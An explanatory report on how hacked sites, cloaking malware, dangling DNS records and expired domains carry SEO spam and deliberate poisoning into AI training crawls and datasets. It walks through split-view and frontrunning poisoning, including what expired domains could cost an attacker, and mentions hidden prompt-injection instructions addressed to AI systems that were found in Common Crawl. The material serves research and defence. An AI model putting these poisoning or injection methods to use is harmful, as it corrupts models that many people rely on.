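# Hacked and abandoned websites as a channel for poisoning AI training data

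## How does a web page become training data?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train it on a large, general body of writing, typically by having it predict missing or following words. They then train it on smaller collections suited to tasks such as answering questions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes both stages. Much of the pretraining text comes from the public web. Models that handle images also depend on the web for pictures and their captions.

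Nobody can check such a collection by hand. Developers have accepted some loss of quality in return for size, because models tolerate a good deal of random error. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that models tolerate deliberate error much less well. Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of material in training data to change a model's behaviour. The poisoner may want a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Data pollution is unwanted material, such as advertising spam, that someone put on the web for another purpose. The two differ in the writer's intention, which a person who finds the text in a corpus years later often cannot determine.

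When a search tool or agent reads a page while answering a question, the page becomes part of the input for that task only, and the model doesn't change. Material learned in training stays in the model for every later user, but it can't be newer than the day data collection stopped, the cutoff date described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

### How Common Crawl chooses its pages

Before anyone can train a model on a page of local history from a small museum's website, a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, has to fetch it. The most important crawler for published training data belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that gives away its archives. Common Crawl publishes roughly one crawl a month. Its August 2026 crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, including 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl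 had visited (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). That is a typical length for a crawl, since the median for the 71 crawls published since January 2019 is 13.1 days (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026).

The crawler works from a private database of known addresses. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, described it on the organisation's mailing list in reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. Addresses come from earlier crawls, a small side crawl and sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. Chance also affects which addresses enter the database. The database drops an address when the crawler has not come across it for 13 months. For each new crawl, the software scores every address based on the page's rank and how long ago the crawler last fetched it, then takes the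 highest-scoring addresses up to a limit for each host and domain. A domain is the registered name, such as example.org, and a host is one server name under it. In reply to Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, Nagel added that the domain's rank determines how many of its addresses the crawler samples.

That rank comes from harmonic centrality. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula as H(v) = Σ 1/d(v, u), summed over every other domain u, where d is the distance between the two domains in links. A domain one link away adds 1 to the museum's score, a domain two links away adds a half, and a domain four links away adds a quarter. The museum therefore ranks well if much of the web lies within a few links of it. Common Crawl also uses PageRank, which scores a domain based on the scores of the domains linking to it, but considers harmonic centrality harder to inflate with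 artificial links.

Neither measure involves reading the page. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared how fully the crawler had covered each of 5.65 million hosts with the share of that host's fetched pages that a quality filter kept, and found almost no relationship (a rank correlation of −0.08). Ostendorff considers this unsurprising because Common Crawl set out to sample the web broadly, not to feed language models. He also found that ranks change slowly, with hosts' positions in one release of the link graph correlating at 0.85 or more with their positions in releases up to about 15 months later. This figure covers hosts in general, not specifically those that changed hands, but it makes it plausible that a domain keeps much of its rank for some time after its owner abandons it.

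No crawl holds the whole web, or even the whole of most sites. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the dataset as a sample, with a randomly selected subset of a site's pages. Common Crawl's chief technology officer, Greg Lindahl, explains that the crawler also returns less and less often to pages that seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026). The museum's history page, untouched for years, may therefore be missing from most recent crawls but present in several old ones. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) tried to model this pattern for the crawls of 2020 to 2025. A model that treated all domains alike did not fit. A model with a core of domains that appear in every crawl and a shell of domains that come and go fit better, though even the shell was not uniform. They also note that no filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

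### From stored response to corpus

When the crawler reaches the museum's page, it stores the server's response as it arrived that day, cutting off only very long files. Common Crawl treats these records as immutable. It also publishes a plain-text version of each crawl. For August 2026, this version is 5.84 tebibytes compressed, compared with 84.78 for the raw responses. Since old crawls stay available, a page captured in 2014 can enter a corpus built today, whatever has happened to the museum since.

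What follows is the curation pipeline, the series of steps that turns a raw crawl into a training corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, sets one out in unusual detail. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl releases, ending in December 2024, and proceeded in this order:

1. Software strips the page's code and extracts the readable text.
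2. A blocklist of web addresses removes known spam and adult sites.
3. Simple rules discard documents that are too short or too long, that contain too many symbols or too much repetition, or that include common spam phrases.
4. A classifier identifies the language, and only documents with English text stay in.
5. Three rounds of duplicate removal take out exact copies, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across documents.
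6. The developers sort the remainder by topic and quality and mix it with other sources, repeating some documents and leaving others out.

Of 252.6 billion documents, 9.7 billion remained before mixing. The museum's page goes through the same process and may end up in the corpus once, several times or not at all.

Pipelines differ in their details, some of which affect whose version of a page survives. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 96 crawls. They extracted the text themselves because Common Crawl's plain-text files kept too many menus and too much boilerplate. They also tried removing near-duplicates across all the crawls at once, but the results were worse than they expected. In a 2013 crawl they examined, the tenth of the text that survived contained more advertising and more incoherent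 lists of keywords than the nine tenths that were removed. Good pages tend to recur from crawl to crawl, so removing repeated pages can remove them disproportionately. They settled on treating each crawl separately and keeping one randomly chosen copy from each cluster of near-duplicates. The Olmo 3 developers compared documents across crawls and kept the most recent copy in each cluster. If the museum's page changed slightly over the years, the Olmo 3 rule favours the version left by the last person to edit it.

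Most of these filters work on the text alone. According to Ostendorff, pipelines' quality signals ignore the host and its place in the web, except for domain blocklists and collections that start from links shared on social media. A text filter can reject a page that reads like spam, but it has no information about who controlled the museum's site on the day it was crawled.

### How much rests on Common Crawl

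Open corpora's dependence on Common Crawl is well documented. Common Crawl pages supply 76.1 per cent of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix, compared with 13.6 per cent from academic PDFs and 0.04 per cent from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists two filtered versions of Common Crawl, FineWeb-2 and Nemotron-CC, among the main text sources for its Apertus 1.5 models, released in July 2026. Developers often use Common Crawl through derived corpora like these. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) records that, among earlier models, Google's T5 drew on it through a corpus called C4, and Falcon through one called RefinedWeb. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study that found at least 64 per cent of 47 language models published between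 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

Paris and colleagues, who work for Common Crawl, call it the foundation of most open and commercial pretraining datasets. The claim about commercial datasets is harder to confirm. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. For 27 of these, the developers had published the model's weights but little of what went into them. Five of the 27 met the criterion for describing how the data was acquired, and one met the criterion for disclosing public datasets. European law now requires a public summary of training content. By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 80 such summaries for its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, and listed 46 models that needed one but apparently had none. The lab graded the summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's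 Claude Fable 5.1 D+ for usefulness.

Penedo and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, so outsiders can only infer how much the strongest current models rely on Common Crawl. But private crawlers visit the same public web, and there is no reason to suppose they reach fewer hacked or abandoned sites.

### Index datasets and snapshot datasets

Common Crawl is a snapshot dataset, which means it publishes stored copies of web content. Other collections are index datasets, which list web addresses and leave each user to download the content. For example, LAION-5B, a collection for training image models, contains five billion image addresses, each with a caption. According to Carlini and colleagues, the usual reasons for publishing only an index are privacy, copyright and the cost of storing several hundred terabytes.

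The choice of form determines when an outsider's change matters. Suppose somebody gains control of the museum's website and replaces a photograph. If the change is live when a crawler visits to take a snapshot, it remains in the stored copy even if the museum repairs the site the next morning. A change made a day after the visit cannot affect that snapshot, though a later one may include it. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for changing a page just before a snapshot.

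A user of an index dataset downloads whatever each address serves that day, which may be years after the dataset's makers looked at it. An outsider who gains control of the address in the meantime can change the picture, but not the caption, which is stored in the published list. Two users who download in different months may therefore train on different pictures under the same caption. Deliberately exploiting this gap is called split-view poisoning, and one way to do it is to register a lapsed domain name.

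A cryptographic hash can reveal such a change. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and altering any part of the file changes the fingerprint.

### Who is trusted to do what

Four parties stand between the museum's page and a model. The site owner is responsible for the page's content and for keeping outsiders from changing it. The domain registrar, which registers the site's name, keeps that name assigned to its holder as long as the holder renews it. Carlini and colleagues compare this to a short lease, because anyone may be able to take over the name once the fees stop. The dataset maintainer is responsible for choosing and describing the material honestly and, for a snapshot dataset, storing it faithfully. The downloader fetches what the maintainer listed and checks it against any hashes the maintainer supplied, often using a tool written by someone else.

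The maintainer and the downloader know that they are handling training data, but the owner may not know that the page is in a corpus. Neither the owner nor the registrar has made any commitment to the people who train on the page. Carlini and colleagues assumed that maintainers and downloaders behave honestly, and that the attacker has limited resources and can alter the content at only a small number of addresses. They concentrated on expired domains and pages that an attacker can edit briefly. They left breaking into a working website out of scope, remarking only that it would make the attacks more successful.

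## How do hacked sites and injected spam get into crawls?

Carlini and colleagues left break-ins out of their study of poisoning, but criminals break into working websites on a large scale, often to make another site, such as an online casino, appear higher in search results. Raising a site's position in search results is called search engine optimisation, or SEO. A compromised site is a legitimate website where an outsider has gained the ability to add or change content. Injected SEO spam is the text, links or pages that the outsider adds to raise another site's position.

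The campaigns that security researchers documented in 2025 and 2026 targeted search rankings and the people who rely on them. If the spam ended up in a training crawl, that was a side effect, so it counts as data pollution rather than data poisoning.

A casino's pages on a new, unknown domain have no standing with a search engine, however many it publishes. Google uses links from other sites, or backlinks, to discover pages and judge which search terms they suit. It also grades those links, and since its 2012 Penguin update, a large number of poor ones can bring a penalty, as Cisco Talos' *UAT-8099*, an October 2025 analysis of a Chinese-speaking crime group, explains. A link from a university is therefore worth much more to a spammer than a link from a new page. The group Talos studied chose servers with a good reputation in their region. Spammers also put text on legitimate sites to get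 past search engines' spam filters, according to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024). People trust these sites too, since a search result under a government address looks safe to click.

Common Crawl's rankings are also based on links, so the inbound links that make a university's server worth hacking should lead the crawler to take more of the university's pages. This is an inference from how the two systems work, not a measurement on hacked sites.

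### What outsiders add, and what a crawler stores

An attacker's simplest method is to add new pages, sometimes a great many, under a trusted domain name. In its review of website malware for 2024, the hosting company GoDaddy describes Japanese-language campaigns that build extensive networks of doorway pages, which exist only to appear in search results and send visitors on to another page. The security company Hunt.io, in *Widespread gov.br Subdomain Abuse*, reported more than 630,000 spam URLs under hijacked subdomains (names such as archive.example.org, created under a registered domain) of the Brazilian government's domain.

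Some attackers put spam under an institution's domain without touching its web server. Infoblox's *Domain Shadowing* (2026) describes groups that gained access to government and school domains and used their reputation to promote illegal gambling sites. The groups exploited DNS records, which direct a browser from a name to a server. CircleID's *Attackers Hijack Government and School DNS Records to Promote Illegal Gambling* reports two operations across three countries and warns that conventional website monitoring may overlook them. Cyble's *Borrowed Trust* (2026) reports Thai gambling pages under the names of 163 organisations in more than 30 countries and traces them to cloud settings the organisations had abandoned.

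If the server sends such a page to every visitor, a training crawler that finds the address stores the page like any other from that institution. The stored record includes the institution's domain but not who wrote the text. Common Crawl limits how many pages it collects from each host and domain, so any one crawl would probably miss most of a batch of 630,000 addresses.

Attackers also add links or text to existing pages, often in a form readers won't notice, such as white type on a white background. The page's styling hides this text in a browser. A crawler that stores the server's response saves both the text and the styling, and software can read the hidden words as easily as the rest.

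In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, for instructions addressed to AI systems. They confirmed 12,075 of them on 9,676 pages, and drew more examples from two services that scan internet-connected servers. Across all three sources, about 70 per cent of the instructions were in places that browsers do not display, such as comments in the page's code, metadata and the headers that a server sends ahead of a page. Many of the others were in tiny type or in a colour that matched the background. The study is good evidence that crawls keep hidden text, but it provides little evidence about hacking, because site operators themselves had placed four fifths of the Common Crawl examples.

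Spammers can post in a comment section without hacking the site. If the server sends the comments as part of the page, the crawler stores them along with the article. In the Common Crawl sample, Khodayari and colleagues attributed 220 instructions, or 1.8 per cent, to users' comments and similar posts on 81 hosts. These instructions were not advertisements, but a comment advertising a casino would enter the crawl in the same way.

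A site's own search function can also produce spam. Many search pages repeat the words a visitor types, so a search for the name of a porn site creates a page under the host's address that contains that name. MIT Technology Review found that Google had indexed a search results page on a US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese-language porn site. The porn site's name also appeared in the token vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A crawler that requested the address would store the results as an ordinary page from a government health agency.

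The most elaborate form of injected spam uses cloaking, which means serving one version of a page to crawlers and another to human visitors. Steding-Jessen and Hoepers, who work for Brazil's national computer emergency response team, describe how it works there in *Fighting Malicious SEO Campaigns at a National Level* (2025). The attackers add a module to the web server software of a legitimate site. When a search engine's crawler requests a page, the module fetches text and links from a machine the attackers control and serves them as the site's own. The spam never appears among the site's files, and someone who types in the address gets the normal page, so the site's staff could look at it every day and notice nothing.

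On the website of a Brazilian educational institution, for example, a request made under the name of Googlebot, Google's crawler, returned text and links that an ordinary request did not. One of the links led to an address that seemed to be about a football match. A direct request for that address returned a "page not found" error. A request that appeared to come from Google's search results returned a five-second countdown and then a redirect to another site.

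### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

ESET's *GhostRedirector poisons Windows servers* identifies at least 65 servers hacked by a group that the security company first detected in December 2024 and named GhostRedirector. The count combines reports from ESET's security products up to April 2025 with an internet scan in June. Most of the servers were in Brazil, Peru, Thailand, Vietnam and the United States, though companies based in the other four countries appeared to be renting most of the American ones. The victims came from several sectors, including insurance, retail, healthcare and education.

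GhostRedirector's module changed the server's response only for Google's crawler. ESET believes the group sold this as a service to promote gambling sites. Its researchers could not get the attackers' server to return any of the spam, so they inferred the content from the module's design and earlier cases.

A much larger operation used malware called BadIIS, named after IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Elastic Security Labs' *BADIIS to the Bone* reports more than 1,800 compromised Windows servers. China had 46.1 per cent of them and Vietnam 35.8 per cent, while India, Brazil and South Korea had between 3 and 4 per cent each. Government and public administration systems made up about 8 per cent of the victims. The researchers found clusters of victims through the lists of links that the attackers supplied for search crawlers. The operation made money by sending people to gambling sites,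 pornography and cryptocurrency scams, including one that imitated a South Korean exchange.

Elastic's researchers found that when a search crawler requests a real page, the malware inserts links near the top. Most of these links lead to non-existent pages on the same site, and the rest link the infected sites to one another. If the crawler requests a non-existent page, the malware replaces the error message with a spam page and sends the code for a successful request. One infected server can therefore give a search engine an open-ended supply of pages.

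Elastic Security Labs identified the operators as UAT-8099, which Cisco Talos had described a few months before. Talos had found affected servers in India, Thailand, Vietnam, Canada and Brazil, at universities, technology firms and telecommunications providers. Cisco Talos' *UAT-8099* follow-up of January 2026 records new activity between August 2025 and early 2026 in India, Pakistan, Thailand, Vietnam and Japan. Some of the group's malware didn't depend on cloaking, and Talos analysed variants that could replace the homepage, or every page on the server, for both search crawlers and human visitors. A site's staff would notice this immediately if they still looked at the site.

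Brazil has its own campaign, which Check Point Research named Gambling Goblin. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gambling Goblin Turns Brazilian Government Sites Into SEO Weapons* (2026), it has run since mid-2025, and its victims include a ministry, a national agency, a state legislature, several public audit courts, local news organisations and healthcare providers. Municipal administrations made up the largest share. The attackers' modules sent selected visitors to pages that imitated well-known app stores and shopping sites and promoted online betting. Check Point thinks the country's fast-growing betting market attracted the attackers.

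Hacked sites also serve purposes other than promoting gambling. *FBI ties SEO poisoning on hacked WordPress sites to $28 million* (Rijo, 2026) covers an FBI warning about Gootloader, malware that used more than 1,000 hacked sites running WordPress, a popular program for managing websites. Its operators targeted lawyers through legal searches for which few other pages competed, and the FBI linked the scheme to $28 million in ransoms. Pages built for such searches presumably contain legal vocabulary, so checking a corpus only for casino advertisements could miss them.

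These counts can't sensibly be added together, because Elastic and Talos were partly looking at the same group and the investigators used different units. Some counted servers, while others counted organisations or web addresses. One server may host several websites, and one website may hold thousands of spam pages. The number of pages matters most for a training corpus, and the Brazilian subdomain count comes closest to measuring it.

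The named campaigns are also only part of the activity. Steding-Jessen and Hoepers stress that they found many different modules, not a single piece of malware, on several operating systems and kinds of web server. They add that reports on international campaigns looked very different from what they were seeing in Brazil.

### How many sites, and for how long

The best available broader count comes from GoDaddy's analysis of 70.8 million scans from 2024 by SiteCheck, a public tool that checks any web address a user submits. GoDaddy found 1,176,701 infected sites and gives the infection rate as 1.66 per cent. It detected SEO spam on 422,741 sites. There were 117,393 detections of Japanese spam and 79,817 of gambling spam, and their total is almost half the number of sites with SEO spam.

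That rate is the number of infected sites divided by the number of scans, not an estimate for the web as a whole. If people scanned some sites repeatedly, the share of distinct sites with an infection was higher. But people are presumably more likely to scan a site when they suspect a problem, which would make infections more common in the sample than on the web in general. The tool also checks the version of a site that a typical browser user would see, so it can miss spam served only to search crawlers.

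This last limitation matters less for training data than for site security. A crawler that the spammer's software does not recognise should receive roughly what a browser receives, so a training crawler could have collected much of the spam that SiteCheck found. This is an inference, because GoDaddy did not compare its list with any crawl.

The largest category in GoDaddy's data, malware and malicious redirects, affected 822,651 sites but probably contributes a smaller amount of readable text. Many of these infections are scripts that send visitors to a scam on another site. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, note that the major AI companies' crawlers do not run a page's JavaScript. Such a crawler would store the attacker's code with the site's normal text but would not follow the script to the scam.

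There is much less evidence on how long infections last. Few site administrators responded to reports from Steding-Jessen and Hoepers' team, and those who did could not find the underlying cause. Several removed the malicious modules, but attackers compromised the sites again two or three days later. These observations come from people who handle such cases and include no sample size or average.

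The investigators mostly dated campaigns rather than individual sites, and a campaign can last for years while individual sites drop out and are replaced. Gambling Goblin had been active for more than a year when Check Point published its findings in September 2026. Elastic Security Labs traced an older campaign with similar web addresses back to mid-2023 and found that some servers from its earlier phases were still working.

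Common Crawl releases a new crawl roughly every month, so an infection that lasted a year would overlap with about a dozen crawls, but one the owner removed within a week could come and go between two visits to the affected page. Cleaning the site does not remove spam from crawls that already contain it.

### Do training crawlers get the cloaked version?

Cloaked spam can enter a training crawl only if the malware serves it to the training crawler. Published analyses suggest that much of the malware would not. GhostRedirector's module responded to Google's crawler. Elastic Security Labs found that BadIIS targeted the crawlers of Google, Bing and the Korean services Naver and Daum, and the list published by Cisco Talos adds Chinese search engines such as Baidu and Sogou. Sucuri's *Google Sees Spam, You See Your Site* (2026) describes malware that targeted search crawlers, including those of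 Google, Bing and Baidu, but not people using ordinary browsers.

All of this malware relies on the name that a visitor's software declares. Sucuri's *Malware Intercepts Googlebot via IP-Verified Conditional Logic* describes other malware that also checks whether the request comes from a legitimate Google network address before serving spam. A crawler outside Google's network would receive the clean page even if it used Google's name.

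Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself by its own name, so under rules like these it would store the museum's real history page and miss the casino links served to Google's crawler. It would also seldom find the invented pages, because only the version for search crawlers links to them. If a company trained a model on pages from its own search crawler, however, those pages would include the spam. Variants that replace pages for every visitor would affect any crawler.

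These conclusions come from reading the malware's rules. Nobody appears to have tested them by requesting pages from many hacked sites under a training crawler's name and comparing the results with what Google's crawler gets.

In the closest measurement, which covers websites in general, Chen and colleagues tested whether sites treat AI systems differently from people. They requested pages as the Chrome browser and then under 15 other identities, including three crawlers that collect training data, while keeping the software and network connection the same. Because pages also change by themselves, for example when an advertisement rotates, they fetched each page three times as Chrome and counted only differences larger than this natural variation. They set their thresholds so that chance would flag at most 1 per cent of sites, and the method detected 97 per cent of the differences they planted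 as a test.

Chen and colleagues compared Chrome with ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT gives when it fetches a page for a user, on the 10,000 most popular sites. The two received the same page on 74 per cent of sites, while 21 per cent refused ChatGPT-User and 5 per cent sent it a different page. Refusal rates for the AI identities ranged from 18 to 28 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for an unknown bot and 0.5 per cent for Firefox. A different page may simply be shorter or easier for software to read, rather than deceptive. They found that content written only for AI agents was rare, although they cite reports from 2026 of sponsored text, a defamatory biography and decoy pages that sites showed only to AI systems.

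Popular sites, at least, therefore refuse crawlers more often than they serve them altered content. The study provides little evidence about compromised sites, which are probably scarce among the 10,000 most visited and which follow rules written by attackers rather than owners. The researchers also sent their requests from a university, a home connection and a data centre, none of which used an AI company's published network addresses. They knew that this mattered, because a genuine AI fetcher using its company's own addresses received 77 per cent of the pages that had refused their imitation of it. Malware that verifies addresses in the way Sucuri described would have shown the clean page to their imitation of Google's crawler.

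## What happens to a dataset when the domains in it expire?

A hacked site still has an owner who may notice the spam and remove it. When a domain expires, an outsider can legally register it, and there may be nobody left watching the site. Suppose the small museum closes and no one pays the yearly fee for its domain. The history page disappears, but other websites still link to it, and any index dataset that includes the museum's photographs still lists their addresses.

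### How a domain changes hands

*Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari et al., 2026) describes the usual stages a domain name goes through when it expires, for generic endings such as .com and .org. The registrar must notify the holder and, once the registration lapses, display an expiry notice. The holder can normally renew without a penalty for about 30 to 45 days. A 30-day redemption period follows, so the holder has a little over two months in total to recover the name. The name then awaits deletion for five days, after which anyone can register it. Country endings such as .uk and .de follow national rules, which vary widely.

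Specialist companies compete to register valuable names the moment they become free, which is called dropcatching. Lauinger and colleagues studied this competition in 2017 and 2018, and Muzammil and colleagues cite their work as showing that names can be re-registered less than a second after release. No standard exists for telling internet users that a domain has a new holder.

The new holder also gets the domain's residual trust, meaning its reputation and the links and dataset entries that still point to it. Security researchers were studying this well before anyone connected it with training data. In 2014, Moore and Clayton examined domains that American banks had used before closing or merging. According to a summary by Muzammil and colleagues, malicious actors had re-registered a third of those that expired. Lever and colleagues formalised the concept of residual trust in 2016 and identified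 27,000 re-registered domains on public blocklists over six years. In 2022, So and colleagues registered 201 expired domains and found that they still attracted substantial traffic. A new holder can also sometimes receive email meant for the old one, or get into the old holder's accounts on other services by requesting a password reset, according to *Used domain names are valuable*, an article from SIDN, the Dutch domain registry.

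In October 2026, AIR Research Lab reported that it had tried about 2,000 searches an AI agent might make. The results covered roughly 6,500 sites, including 36 whose domains nobody held any longer (Lagonsin, 2026, *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites*). A page that an attacker placed on one of these domains would affect the agent's current task, not its training. Antipov (2026) notes in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* that AIR gave no evidence of mass break-ins through these domains.

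### Who buys expired domains

Muzammil and colleagues used registration records to count 1.5 million re-registrations of expired domains over 32 days in July and August 2025, or about 46,600 a day. More than 210,000 of these domains had already expired and been re-registered at least once before. Infoblox's *Drop Something?* (2026) reports a similar rate for the first half of 2026, with more than 50,000 a day under generic endings and around 65,000 when country endings are included. That is close to a fifth of all new registrations, according to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*. Muzammil and colleagues give a share of only 1 per cent, but they divide by 144.6 million registrations in a month, a total so large that it probably includes more than new names. The daily counts are safer to compare, though they are not fully independent, since Muzammil and colleagues worked with Infoblox,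 which sells DNS security services.

Infoblox's business customers looked up only 66,000 of these 1.5 million names during the study. Existing threat lists and the researchers' own classifier marked 9,171 of those, or 13.9 per cent, as malicious. The rest counted as benign, a label that covers parking pages, error messages and half-built sites as well as real ones. Of the 3,841 malicious sites that the threat lists had missed, 3,039 were for gambling, 312 for adult content and 308 for scams.

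Some of these domains had long histories. One that a golf club had used since 1998 now promotes a slot-machine app for Indonesian players. An equally old site about books on clothing became a directory of Vietnamese betting services. An academic conference's former domain, created only in 2023, now hosts gambling content too. The buyers want visitors and search rankings, as do the people who inject SEO spam, so any of their text that reaches a training corpus is data pollution.

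Buyers pay for the reputation of an expired domain. TechRadar describes an operation that Infoblox calls Sable Squirrel, which controls more than 10,000 domains, mostly to support pirated sports broadcasts that draw customers to gambling. Infoblox estimates by extrapolation that the operation has spent over $7 million on expired names. If it bought most of its domains this way, it paid roughly $700 each. A buyer who only wants control of images in a dataset can choose much cheaper names, because an image's place in the dataset doesn't depend on how well its domain ranks today.

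### Subdomains that outlive the service behind them

An organisation can lose control of a subdomain while still paying for the domain. It may have pointed the subdomain at a cloud service with a CNAME record, a DNS entry that makes one name an alias for another. If it later cancels the service but forgets to delete the record, the alias points to a resource that no longer exists, which security researchers call a dangling record. An outsider who can claim the missing resource from the cloud company then controls what appears under the organisation's name. The gambling pages that Cyble found relied on abandoned cloud settings of this general kind.

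The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lost control of a subdomain in February 2025. It had given up a site on Microsoft's Azure cloud but left the DNS record in place. Hundreds of new addresses appeared under the subdomain and ranked higher in search results because of the CDC's reputation. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that addresses on the agency's domain were advertising pornographic videos, and Portal and Burton (2025) then traced the case in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor*. They named the group responsible Hazy Hawk and found that since at least December 2023 it had taken over subdomains or cloud resources of dozens of major organisations, including government bodies, universities and large accounting firms. One subdomain had belonged to a French government site for the Olympic Games, which officials took down after the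 event without removing the DNS record.

Hazy Hawk's pages led visitors through a chain of redirects to scams and malware. To disguise them, the group often copied material from respectable websites. It cloned pages such as the New York Times front page and built its fake video pages on a template taken from the American broadcaster PBS. Portal and Burton point out that most of the content would look legitimate to a crawler. A training crawl could therefore store genuine newspaper text under the name of an organisation that never published it, along with the titles of the fake videos. Portal and Burton did not check whether this had happened in any crawl.

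Portal and Burton consider this kind of hijacking much harder than re-registering an expired domain. They believe the group needs commercial DNS data and a good deal of manual work, because cloud companies respond differently to requests for missing resources and some have added protections. The hijacking also leaves less evidence for dataset researchers, because the registration of the main domain never changes.

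### Split-view poisoning

In a paper posted in 2023 and published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, Carlini and colleagues describe an index dataset as a list of web addresses, each paired with fixed data, usually a caption or label. The maintainer collects the item at each address, and a user downloads it later. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what the address serves between those two times, so the user receives different content from what the maintainer collected.

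In split-view poisoning, the attacker has only the published list of addresses to work from and can't add his own. He doesn't need to know when anyone will download the data, as he would in a frontrunning attack, because every download made while he holds the domain will include whatever he serves there. The attack works only if users don't check hashes.

He can choose cheap domains that host many listed images to get the most images for his money, or domains whose images have particular captions to target a particular subject. In the museum's case, he would gain every photograph that the dataset lists under its domain.

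### How much of each dataset was for sale

Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for expired domains. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups showed that the name did not exist. This strict test excludes domains that lapsed and already have new holders, as well as those whose sites have merely gone offline.

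The researchers counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar was offering it for sale in August 2022. They left out domains that squatters held for resale, because buying those tends to be slow and expensive. They ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy. The table shows five of the datasets. The last column shows the number of complete downloads, which they measured separately.

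| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

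Even these small percentages amount to many images. In LAION-400M, 0.71 per cent is about 2.9 million images, and the 0.05 per cent that $1,000 would buy is about 200,000. In COYO-700M, the expired share is more than 11 million images. The gap between the two columns reflects the budget as well as the supply of domain names, so someone with more money could buy more.

Carlini and colleagues see a direct relationship between a dataset's age and the share of it on expired domains. The oldest datasets, which contain photographs of celebrities' faces, have the highest shares. The pattern is looser among the newer ones, as COYO-700M had a higher share than the older LAION-400M and CC3M. The makers' choice of sources presumably matters too.

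Some of a dataset's domains can expire before it is released. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, the day Kakao Brain, a South Korean AI company, released it. They found that 0.1 per cent of its images were on expired domains that someone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. The company had taken nearly a year to collect the dataset, which left time for some of the first domains it visited to expire before the release.

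Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at Google Domains' prices in July 2023, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for no more than $60 a year. That share of LAION-400M is about 41,000 images. They chose 0.01 per cent because earlier experiments had poisoned models with that share or less, and their own simulated attack on an image model needed far fewer images. The price covers only registration, and an attacker waiting for a particular company to download the data might have to pay it for several years.

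The estimate leaves out some ways of taking control of the same images. A dataset that lists pictures in cloud storage could be open to the kind of takeover that Hazy Hawk practises. Portal and Burton found that the group had claimed an abandoned Amazon storage area in March 2025. The lookups by Carlini and colleagues would have missed such a takeover because Amazon's own domain has not expired. The figures are therefore a minimum for changes of control in general, though a fair measure of what was for sale on the open market.

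### Were people still downloading the lists?

Buying an expired domain can poison a dataset only for people who download it after the purchase. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one: the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. From August 2022, they ran a server that logged the time of each request, the URL requested and a scrambled form of the visitor's IP address.

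About 15 million requests arrived every month, roughly six a second. Search engines, other crawlers and ordinary visitors were responsible for many of them, so the researchers needed a rule for recognising a dataset download. They counted one only when a single network address met two conditions within a period:

- It requested at least 90 per cent of the dataset's images on the domains they had bought, including at least one from each of the six.
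- At least half of all its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset.

A general crawler would probably fail the second condition because it would also request other pages on the domains, and someone following an old link would fail the first. For CC3M, 2,401 network addresses requested images in an average month. Of these, 2,007 met the second condition, 70 met the first, and 64 met both. The table of results gives a lower figure of at least 29 complete downloads a month.

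The order of the requests is separate evidence that many visitors were working through the lists. The lists arrange their images at random, not by site or alphabetically, yet these visitors requested images from the unrelated domains in exactly the listed order, which is hard to explain any other way. Some finished in a few hours, and others took weeks. Also, 77 per cent of the traffic came with a browser name written into img2dataset, the most widely used program for downloading such datasets.

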